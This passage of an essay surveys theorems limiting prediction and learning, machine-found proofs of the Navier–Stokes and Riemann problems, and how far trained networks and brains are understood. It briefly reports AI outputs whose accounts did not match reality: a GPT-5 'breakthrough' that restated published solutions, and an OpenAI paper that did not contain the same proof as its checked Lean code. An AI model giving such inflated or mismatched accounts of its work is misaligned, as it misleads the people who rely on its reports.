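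Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible. Calude and colleagues quote notes by the writer Rudy Rucker, in which Gödel says that such a theory would predict what a person will do from heredity and environment. He saw that a mischievous person who learned the theory could do the opposite of what it predicted, and concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it. A less surprising conclusion is that some predictions are correct only if the person doesn't hear them. If someone always turns the opposite way from the one she is told she will turn, no prediction announced to her will be correct. A researcher who understood her could still write down the correct prediction and keep it hidden until she had turned.

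## What theorems about prediction and learning rule out

A computer program can do the opposite of whatever another program predicts, like the mischievous person Gödel imagined. Mathematicians have used this trick to prove exact limits on prediction, mostly for a simple task in which a predictor sees the digits so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next one. Such a theorem may limit which learners people can build, what they can prove about a learner, or how well they can understand it, but one of these limits doesn't necessarily imply the others.

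### The ideal predictor

Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours hypotheses with short programs, also yields an ideal predictor. It considers every program that might be producing the sequence and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program loses all its weight if it prints a wrong digit or will never print another digit. In the simplest version, the predictor guesses the digit whose programs have the larger total weight.

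This predictor makes few mistakes. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after k mistakes at most 2⁻ᵏ is left. If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, that program always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

No computer can run this predictor, because that would require determining which programs will never print another digit, which is a version of the halting problem. But people can understand why it works, since the explanation takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Computers can run large trained networks, but people do not understand why those work.

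Salamon and colleagues compare Solomonoff's theory with the theory of computers. Turing showed that one simple machine could in principle run any program, but not that such a machine would be fast enough to be useful. Fairly simple general-purpose computers turned out to be practical. Nobody yet knows whether fairly simple general-purpose learners can be practical too.

### A sequence that defeats each predictor

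Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no predictor that a computer can run is nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run it and print the opposite of each prediction.

One simple predictor predicts 1 for the first digit and then always predicts that the previous digit will repeat. It is wrong every time if each digit is the opposite of its prediction. It first predicts 1, so the first digit is 0. It then predicts 0, so the second digit is 1, and then 1, so the third digit is 0. Continuing this way gives the sequence 010101…

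The pattern in 010101… is easy to see, and a programmer could add a rule to predict alternation whenever the digits have alternated so far. The improved predictor fails on 0010101… instead. After the first 0 it expects a 1, so we make the second digit another 0. Since the digits have not alternated from the start, the predictor goes back to expecting repeats and is wrong about every later digit.

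The program that prints such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. The sequence is therefore barely more complex, in Kolmogorov's sense, than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity of up to a million bits must itself have complexity of about a million bits. Randomizing the predictor's guesses would not help, because the program could always print whichever digit the predictor was less likely to guess.

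This theorem limits what anyone can build, even if the predictor has unlimited time and memory. A short learning algorithm can still learn complicated things. For example, a simple program that looks for repetition will learn any block of digits that repeats forever, even if the block is a million coin tosses long. The theorem rules out only a short program that can learn *everything* up to a high level of complexity. People can't do that either, since a few lines of code can produce digits that nobody could tell from coin tosses.

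Legg also proved that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. A single simple predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program can compute the nth digit within 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. For the 300th digit, that allows about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hardly anything in nature could be using more steps than that to produce a sequence. However, the simple predictor is even slower, because it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. If predictors have to be fast, the original trick works again, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra time.

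### What nobody can prove about a powerful predictor

Legg's own example of a powerful predictor is easy to understand, although he expected complex predictors to be so hard to analyse that research on them would have to become mainly experimental. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one that has matched the sequence so far. It must be given the number of these programs that will print forever, so that it can work out how long to wait for slow ones. That number takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity, but a reader can understand the design without knowing it.

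Legg's second result, however, is that once n is large enough, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. They therefore can't prove that a predictor of this kind has the right number. Suppose a formal system that proves only truths could prove that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program would need only the system's rules and the number one million, so the predictor would have a short description. But any predictor that powerful has a complexity of at least about a million bits, so no such proof exists.

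Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of formal system, proofs stop being possible at around 1,000 bits, about the information in 200 words of English. Someone might still build a more powerful predictor by luck or experiment, and might understand its design. The theorem also applies only to the claim that a predictor will eventually learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. People can prove more modest claims, as they can for the one-weight learner. Legg suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors' resources, though he expected this to make the mathematics much harder.

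### No free lunch

Another group of theorems, known as the No Free Lunch theorems, assumes that every possible world is equally likely. Suppose a learner has seen the sun rise on 10,000 days. The sun rises tomorrow in exactly half of the possible continuations, so a learner that expects sunrise does no better on average than one that expects darkness. This average counts only mistakes on cases the learner has not already seen, as in Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). David Wolpert published No Free Lunch theorems about learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, about search in 1997.

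Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely problems if, and only if, rearranging the values in any problem always gives another problem in the set. For example, if every shuffling of a landscape's heights were equally likely, someone looking for the highest point would do no better on average by walking uphill than by visiting places at random. In real landscapes, neighbouring places usually have similar heights, so the shufflings are not equally likely. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

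An average over all possible worlds is almost entirely an average over noise, meaning data that can barely be compressed. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in 10²⁹ strings of 1,000 bits has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, point out that such data are extremely uncommon in practice. They argue that real problems share much structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data.

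The No Free Lunch theorems therefore rule out building a learner that is best in every possible world, but nobody needs one. They don't stop people from understanding the learners that work in this world. However, an explanation of a learner's success must also describe something about the world, because the same learner would do no better than chance in a random one. As Salamon and colleagues put it, if there is a general intelligence useful for many tasks, those tasks must share a "general intelligibility".

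### Tasks with no fastest method

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program. For any program that does such a task, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs. For some of these tasks, the second program needs fewer than 1,000 steps where the first needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a third program improves on the second in the same way.

For a task like this, every method can be improved on, so Kaarel's question of how one should think has no final answer. Blum's theorem rules out building the best possible solver for some tasks, though it does not prevent anyone from understanding a solver that works. Blum had to construct these tasks specially, and nobody has shown that learning a language or designing a bridge is one of them.

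Salamon and colleagues also describe a 2002 algorithm by Marcus Hutter that searches for fast programs. For any problem in a given class, its running time is at most five times the best running time that can be proved for any program, plus a fixed delay. Like a blind search for proofs, the algorithm is short and general but impractical, because the delay is far too long.

In 2002 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a related idea, calling a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict what it will do faster than running it. The one-weight learner is not irreducible. Its distance from the right answer after n rounds is 0.54ⁿ times the original distance, so we can calculate where it will be after 1,000 rounds without going through them. Antihydra may be irreducible, because nobody knows how to tell whether the billionth number in its sequence is odd without, in effect, working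 out the numbers before it.

Salamon and colleagues infer from Blum and Wolfram that there may be no faster way to predict some physical processes than to let them run, and that no finite intelligence can gain insight into every possible system. Wolfram's idea is a proposal about nature, not a theorem about any particular brain or network. If it applied to how a brain learns, people could not predict in detail what the brain would come to know, but they might still understand its typical behaviour, as they do with Antihydra.

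### Learning problems that the axioms do not settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, found a learning task that can't be proved possible or impossible from ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. In this task, an unknown process draws from some finite collection of numbers between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of numbers that will include at least two-thirds of future draws. It must choose its sample size in advance, so it can't keep sampling until it has seen most of the collection.

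They proved that a learner can do this exactly when two players can win a certain game. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) had already described the game. Alice sees a finite set of numbers and sends some of them to Bob, who must write down a finite set that contains them all. The players win if they have a strategy in which Alice never has to send more than some fixed number of them. If they play with whole numbers, she needs to send only the largest, and Bob writes down every whole number from 0 up to it.

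For numbers between 0 and 1, the answer depends on how many of them there are. No endless numbered list can contain them all, so they form a larger infinity than the whole numbers do. If the continuum hypothesis is true, this is the next larger infinity, and mathematicians can put the numbers in an order in which everything before any given number fits on a numbered list. Alice sends whichever of her numbers comes last in this order. Her other numbers are all on that number's list, and she also sends the one furthest down. Bob writes down the list up to that second number and adds the first, so two numbers are always enough. But if infinitely many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers' infinity and this one, no fixed number is enough. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot settle which is true.

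One undecidable task does not prevent people from settling others, so the University of Waterloo (2019) overstated the result when it announced that no mathematical method could ever tell whether an AI-based tool could handle a given task in this model. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, explains that "undecidable" here means that the axioms don't settle the question, not that no algorithm can solve it, as with the halting problem. The result also depends on an infinite supply of numbers. A computer stores numbers to a fixed number of digits, so Bob could write down every possible number without hearing from Alice.

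Later work confirms that infinity matters here. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learners that see only positive examples, such as elephants but never non-elephants. It gives an example of a task that a learner can do by making random choices, while ZFC does not settle whether a learner that makes no random choices can do it. But if all possible examples fit on a numbered list, ordinary mathematics gives the exact conditions under which such a learner can succeed. Anything a brain or computer can record has a finite description, and all finite descriptions fit on such a list. These results limit what people can prove about certain infinite tasks, but they do not prevent anyone from building or understanding a real learner.

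*From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no general test can determine whether a learner can learn to sort objects into two kinds from a limited number of examples. Such learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to how many objects the learner's possible rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the rules include every labelling of the first n objects whenever Antihydra is still running after n steps. Then learning is possible if Antihydra eventually stops and impossible if it never does. The same construction works for any program, so a general test for learnability would solve the halting problem. This again limits what people can find out about a learner in advance, although the paper notes that researchers can usually choose which set of rules to use.

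### Structure that a learner can use

Since no learner succeeds on every problem, a theory of learning has to specify what kind of structure the world has. Tomaso Poggio, who studies brains and machine learning at MIT, has proposed two principles, called sparse compositionality and genericity in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026).

A function is compositionally sparse if it breaks down into a manageable number of steps that each take only a few inputs. For instance, eight numbers can be multiplied in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two results together. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) explains why this favours deep networks, whose many layers can follow the steps. To approximate a function of eight inputs to within 0.1, a network with one hidden layer may need around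 10⁸ adjustable numbers, whereas a deep network that copies the function's structure needs around 800, leaving aside constant factors.

Every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, outlines a proof. Each step of a Turing machine depends only on the machine's state and a few symbols, so its whole run can be drawn as a circuit in which each part has at most three inputs. Replacing each part with a tiny neural network gives a deep network that does the same calculation and is not unreasonably large.

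This shows that a suitable network exists, but not that a learner can find it. Modern encryption relies on functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, as most experts believe, then a 1986 result cited by Danhofer and colleagues implies that no efficient learner can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. This limit applies to people as much as to machines. It also means that sparse compositionality alone can't explain why the world is learnable, because the unlearnable circuits have it too. Learning becomes much easier if someone, such as a good teacher, supplies examples of the intermediate steps.

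Genericity is supposed to explain why simple training methods find good solutions. Poggio and Gabrieli suggest that real-world functions contain simple signals that guide a learner toward a solution. Suppose 21 people vote at random and a learner has to predict which side wins. Each person's vote matches the result about 59 per cent of the time, so every vote is a clue. Now suppose the learner has to predict whether the number of yes votes is odd. Even knowing 20 of the 21 votes doesn't help. Both functions are compositionally sparse, but only the first has simple signals to guide the learner. Poggio and Gabrieli admit that genericity is more conjectural than their first principle.

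*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether the things people want to predict are compositionally sparse. It quotes an earlier conjecture by Poggio's group that this structure comes from the wiring of the human cortex and may reflect how people describe images. If so, the world may look compositional partly because of how people think about it.

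Even if every useful function is compositionally sparse, people may not be able to understand these functions. Poggio's proof requires each step to be simple but allows a very large number of steps, and large trained networks already consist of very many simple steps.

### Towards a mechanics of learning

Most of these theorems describe the worst case, but physicists understand gases by calculating averages, without showing that no gas could ever behave strangely. Simon and colleagues want a similar theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics". It would predict broad features of training without trying to account for every weight.

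Researchers often start with networks simple enough to solve exactly, and deep linear networks are one of the main kinds. A tiny one shows how a long period without visible progress can end quite suddenly. It predicts y by multiplying x by two weights, u and v, which both start at about 0.03. It trains repeatedly on the example x = 1, y = 2, using the usual learning rule with a step size of 0.01, so the product uv should reach 2. After 100 steps uv is only about 0.05, but it is about 1 after 190 steps and 1.9 after 280. Each weight's updates are proportional to the other weight, so learning is very slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow.

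The theory also has practical uses. In ordinary networks, the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider. Theorists who studied infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the training so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find it on a small network, which takes less computation, and use it on a large one. However, the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well on real networks, which are far from infinitely wide.

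Other regularities remain unexplained. A network's error usually falls as a power of the amount of data. If the error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. With a power of −0.2, it takes only 32 times as much. Researchers can measure these powers, but no theory reliably predicts them for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve this and nine other open problems within a decade.

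They also reply to sceptics who say that researchers would have found a theory by now if one existed. They point out that powerful networks are recent and that other sciences took decades to mature. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that progress has been slow, but it is not evidence that the remaining problems have simple solutions.

Simon and colleagues think researchers need both a theory of networks and a theory of data, in response to another objection that they need only the second. Some patterns recur across very different data. In many languages, for example, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common one, and the third a third as often. Many kinds of images and sounds also share statistical patterns. These patterns partly explain why one learning rule can handle so many subjects, but nobody has a general account of which ones matter.

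Byrnes expects many versions of the brain's learning algorithm to work, but the No Free Lunch theorems imply that none of them would work in a world without regularities. To explain the algorithm, neuroscientists who had written it down would still have to find out which features of the world it relies on.

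## What machine-found proofs show about human understanding

If neuroscientists wrote down the brain's learning algorithm but couldn't explain it, they would be in a situation familiar to mathematicians. Since 1976, computers have helped produce proofs that people can check but can't follow, and in 2026 AI systems did this for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Checking and grasping

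In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, an American geometer, argued that mathematicians aim to help people understand mathematics, and that proofs are only a means to this. He mentioned people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the list is no use to them, because they wanted to understand something.

A small theorem shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding why the result is true. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove this for every n, it is enough to check that it holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Someone could confirm both steps and still find the result mysterious. But if she pictures n² as a square of dots, she can see that the next odd number is the number of dots in the L-shaped border that makes the next larger square.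 She can then work out a similar rule for cubes, which she would not have learned from checking the algebra for squares. The layers that enlarge a cube of dots contain 7, 19 and 37 dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³.

Thurston thought that formal writing loses much of this kind of insight. People can think of a derivative as a slope, a speed or the best straight-line approximation to a curve, but these differences start to disappear when someone defines each idea exactly. He also observed that a mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same field within minutes, although the published paper is 15 or 20 pages long.

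Thurston was partly defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) explains that he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had avoided the issues they cared about, especially honest claims and a reliable written record. One of Thurston's own examples supports their case. He wrote that experts had come to believe Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. That proof turned out to have a gap. Understanding the idea of a proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the proof works, and people can also check a proof without understanding it.

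### Three proofs by computer

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by imagining a map that needs five colours and has as few countries as possible. Such a map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country with one of its neighbours, colour the smaller map with four colours, separate them again, and give the first country a colour that none of its three neighbours has.

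Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the imaginary map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ruled out each arrangement by a longer argument of the same general kind. Mathematicians can follow the strategy, but nobody works through all the cases by hand. Thurston thought the proof was controversial mostly because people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

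In the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used the program Coq to check a complete formal proof. The proof was now shorter and more certain, but people still could not check it without a computer.

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved it in 1998. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), their proof consisted of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The text shows that any denser arrangement would contain a cluster of spheres matching one of a finite list of patterns, and the code rules out all the patterns, of which there are thousands. Referees said they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the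 calculations.

Hales responded by starting a project in 2003 to have computers check the text as well as the code. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the result. A computer can check the main argument in about five hours, but it depends on three much larger calculations, which the project also verified. The project resolved the referees' remaining doubt about correctness, but it did not give anyone a simpler reason why the greengrocer's pile is best.

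For some problems, even the strategy explains very little. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue without giving all three numbers in any Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour that many numbers, too many to check one by one, so they wrote the problem as a logical formula that requires every triple to include at least one red number and one blue one. They divided the problem into a million cases, and 800 processor cores took about two days to show that every case fails.

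The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than half a million years to finish it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how other researchers reconstructed the proof and checked it with a formally verified program. They confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cases covered every possibility, but checking the cases took 2,608 days of processor time. Their check assumes that the logical formula correctly expresses the original question, which people can check because the same short rule applies to every triple. But someone who read the whole proof would still have no explanation of why the limit is 7,825, and would have learned little about whether three colours would be enough.

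### AI and the Navier–Stokes equations

AI systems can now find proofs without people supplying the strategy, though some early claims were unreliable. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. An OpenAI model did settle a well-known Erdős conjecture in May 2026, according to Understanding AI.

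That September OpenAI announced a much bigger result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Under OpenAI's theorem, it can if a suitable outside force pushes the fluid. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the theorem does not cover a fluid with no such force.

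OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. The proof passed, and mathematicians generally accepted the result. But NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians had learned very little from the 166-page paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine.

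In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the code and the paper did not contain the same proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, anyone who struggled through the paper was studying a proof that Lean had not checked.

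Within weeks, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote one part of the argument in a more readable form in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. They claim no original mathematical contribution, but they introduce a new model that explains one of the steps more clearly. *Part II* (2026), on the rest of the construction, followed in November. At least some of the original argument's difficulty therefore comes from how it was written, which people can fix.

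### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error there can't be more than about 550, and similar limits apply to larger numbers. Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true, so they wanted a proof mainly to learn why it is true.

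On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. He chose the approach, but Claude supplied some of the key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that Alpöge warned readers his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean.

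The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Some of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. People had to understand the statement, the definitions and the checking process, but not why the hypothesis was true.

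Mathematicians then started looking for the explanation. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes a guide written with the help of several AI systems and a record of other people's work. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation. The table shows how far these efforts had got by early December.

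| Date in 2026 | Version | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | An explanation in ordinary mathematics |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses used in the argument |
| 25 November | A new Lean proof, 76,000 lines | An explanation in ordinary mathematics |
| By the end of November | Two accounts, 1,155 and 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |
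| 2 December | Holtz's short derivation | A proof of one arithmetical bound |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to make the 76,000-line version, removing more than 99 per cent of the original. They also produced a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The shortest version of a proof is therefore not always the easiest to read, and the same might be true of the shortest description of a mind.

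Some of the proof's ideas are beginning to emerge. Root.cz reports that the proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and that one of its main ideas is to construct objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 must be zero. The example does not explain the proof, but a student can understand this kind of reasoning, and mathematicians were using elliptic curves and theta functions in the 19th century.

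### Whether people can catch up

If these early accounts are right, people hadn't proved the Riemann hypothesis because they lacked a way to connect ideas they already had, or the time to work out an enormous number of details, not because the proof required ideas that humans can't form. This seems even more true of the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were already getting close to a solution with the help of AI. A problem can therefore go unsolved for a century even if humans are capable of solving it.

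But these examples can't rule out cognitive closure in general. People had stated both problems, and the AI systems had learned from human mathematics, so these systems may be more likely to find proofs that people can eventually understand. A system that invented its own concepts over many years might produce proofs that are much harder to translate into human terms.

Finding the explanation may also take far longer than finding the proof. Alpöge expects much of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The number theorist Frank Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who had found the right book in a library of every possible book, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Such work may not lead to a proof people can follow unaided, as the four-colour theorem shows, and there may be no short explanation to find.

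Meanwhile, new results are arriving quickly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each manuscript took a week to study, one specialist would need 14 years to study them all. Mathematicians can share the work, but few know any one subject well enough, and some of those few are also studying the Riemann proof.

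Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had formal proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. Later that month, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

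So far, people have made rapid progress in understanding a few famous proofs, while a much larger number have received little attention. This may partly reflect what mathematicians consider worth understanding. They don't need to study every theorem. They already ignore most of the mathematics published each year, and could do the same with most machine-made results. But a proof nobody reads may contain an idea that would have helped them with other problems.

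### If a machine explains the brain first

A correct theory of how the brain learns might also be too large for any one person to grasp. Mathematicians had such a result before AI. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, took about 100 people and more than 10,000 pages. Thurston said that anyone studying mathematical understanding has to consider who understands what, and when. Specialists may together understand a whole proof for a time, but that understanding will be lost if they retire without teaching others, even if the written proof survives in a library.

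An AI system might find a theory of the brain before people do. Suppose it proposed a learning algorithm with a million parts, a machine running it learned to speak as quickly as a child, and recordings suggested that brains use it too. Researchers could then try to simplify the algorithm by removing one part at a time and checking whether the machine still learned.

Simplifying a learning machine would be slower than simplifying a proof, because the machine might need months of training after each change. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the 76,000-line proof took five hours, and it showed that the new version proved exactly the same theorems as the original.

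Researchers would also have to decide what they wanted explained. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses the problem they care about. Mathematicians have an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, even though no one has proved it. Neuroscientists have no comparable statement of what it would mean to explain learning. An account that predicted which neurons would fire might still not explain why a child had formed a new concept.

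People would probably ask the AI system for a simpler explanation, as Rubinstein used AI systems to help write his guide. They would then need to check that the explanation described the algorithm they had tested. The mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code shows that this problem occurs even in mathematics. A clear but inaccurate account of the brain could be more misleading, because people would feel that they understood it. They could test the account by using it to predict the effect of a change to the algorithm, and then making that change.

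## How much of brains and trained networks has been understood

Researchers can find out how hard learning machines are to explain without first having a theory of the brain, because they have built many such machines and can inspect every part of them. Neuroscientists have also tested their methods on a computer chip that engineers already understand.

### Short programs and huge networks

*microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model. The model learns from about 32,000 first names by predicting each letter from the ones before it. After each name, the program adjusts the weights using a more elaborate version of the one-weight learner's rule. The model has 4,192 weights and trains in about a minute on a laptop. It can then invent names such as "karia" and "liole".

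The model chooses among 27 symbols, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name. At first it does no better than guessing at random. After 1,000 names, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely symbols.

A program that trains something like ChatGPT is longer, but people can still read it. Another of Karpathy's programs, nanochat, has about 8,000 lines, including a web page for talking to the model (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Training the model costs about $100. The largest models have far more weights than their programs have lines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Even if K3 needed 100 times as much code as nanochat, it would have 3.5 million weights for every line. Reading all the weights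 at one a second, without stopping, would take almost 89,000 years.

Karpathy says his 200 lines of code contain the whole algorithm and that everything else is "just efficiency". But he also says that engineers must tune the settings of large models precisely and mistakes can waste millions of dollars.

Some of the additions are easy to understand, even without knowing what the model has learned. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that passes information from layer to layer along several parallel channels and mixes them on the way. Training with an earlier version of this design often became unstable when the model had many layers. If mixing strengthened the signal by 10 per cent at each layer, the signal would be about 300 times as strong after 60 layers. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and to add up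 to 1 in every row and column. Suppose two channels carry the values 10 and 2, and each keeps 70 per cent of its own value and takes 30 per cent of the other's. They then carry 7.6 and 4.4. The total is still 12 and neither value exceeds 10, so mixing can't make the signal grow, however many layers there are.

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), Nielsen doubted that a thousand-line program or an easily described neural network could match or exceed human thought. A program that invents names doesn't prove him wrong. But if the same method could match human thought when scaled up, he would have overestimated how complicated the basic algorithm has to be, even if a practical version took far more than a thousand lines.

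None of these line counts includes the training data. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Facts that no rule can shorten

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that, as with artificial networks, the rules by which a brain develops and learns are far easier to understand than the connections they produce. Their main reason is that much of what people know can't be compressed. For example, it takes about 8.5 bits to specify one day out of 365, so a list of a million people's birthdays takes up about a megabyte, and no rule would make it much shorter.

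Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They also report that, as of 2019, engineers could not readily compress networks that recognise a wide range of photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that nobody could make sense of the compressed networks.

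However, the number of weights is only a rough guide to how many facts a network can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of language models from the number of facts they recall. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, is 642 billion. But its estimate for the smaller V4 model, which has 284 billion, is 1.5 trillion, about five times the actual number. For the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion, the estimate is 181 billion when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. The number of facts a model recalls evidently depends on whether it reasons first, as well as on how many weights it has.

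Even if facts can't be compressed, there may be a short explanation of how a network uses them. A telephone directory contains thousands of numbers that follow no rule, yet anyone can understand how to look one up. Similarly, people might learn how a brain stores and retrieves facts about balloons without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording partly accept this, since they suggest dividing an account of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data.

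Lillicrap and Kording are more sceptical about a mid-level theory of what the brain computes. Many neuroscientists hope for something like the physics of gases, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may still carry effects of events from early in the animal's life. They conclude that no compact model could do what the brain does in a complicated world. This is probably true of a model that has to recognise balloons, because it would need the facts about balloons. But a theory of how recognition works could leave those facts out, just as a network's training code leaves out the data.

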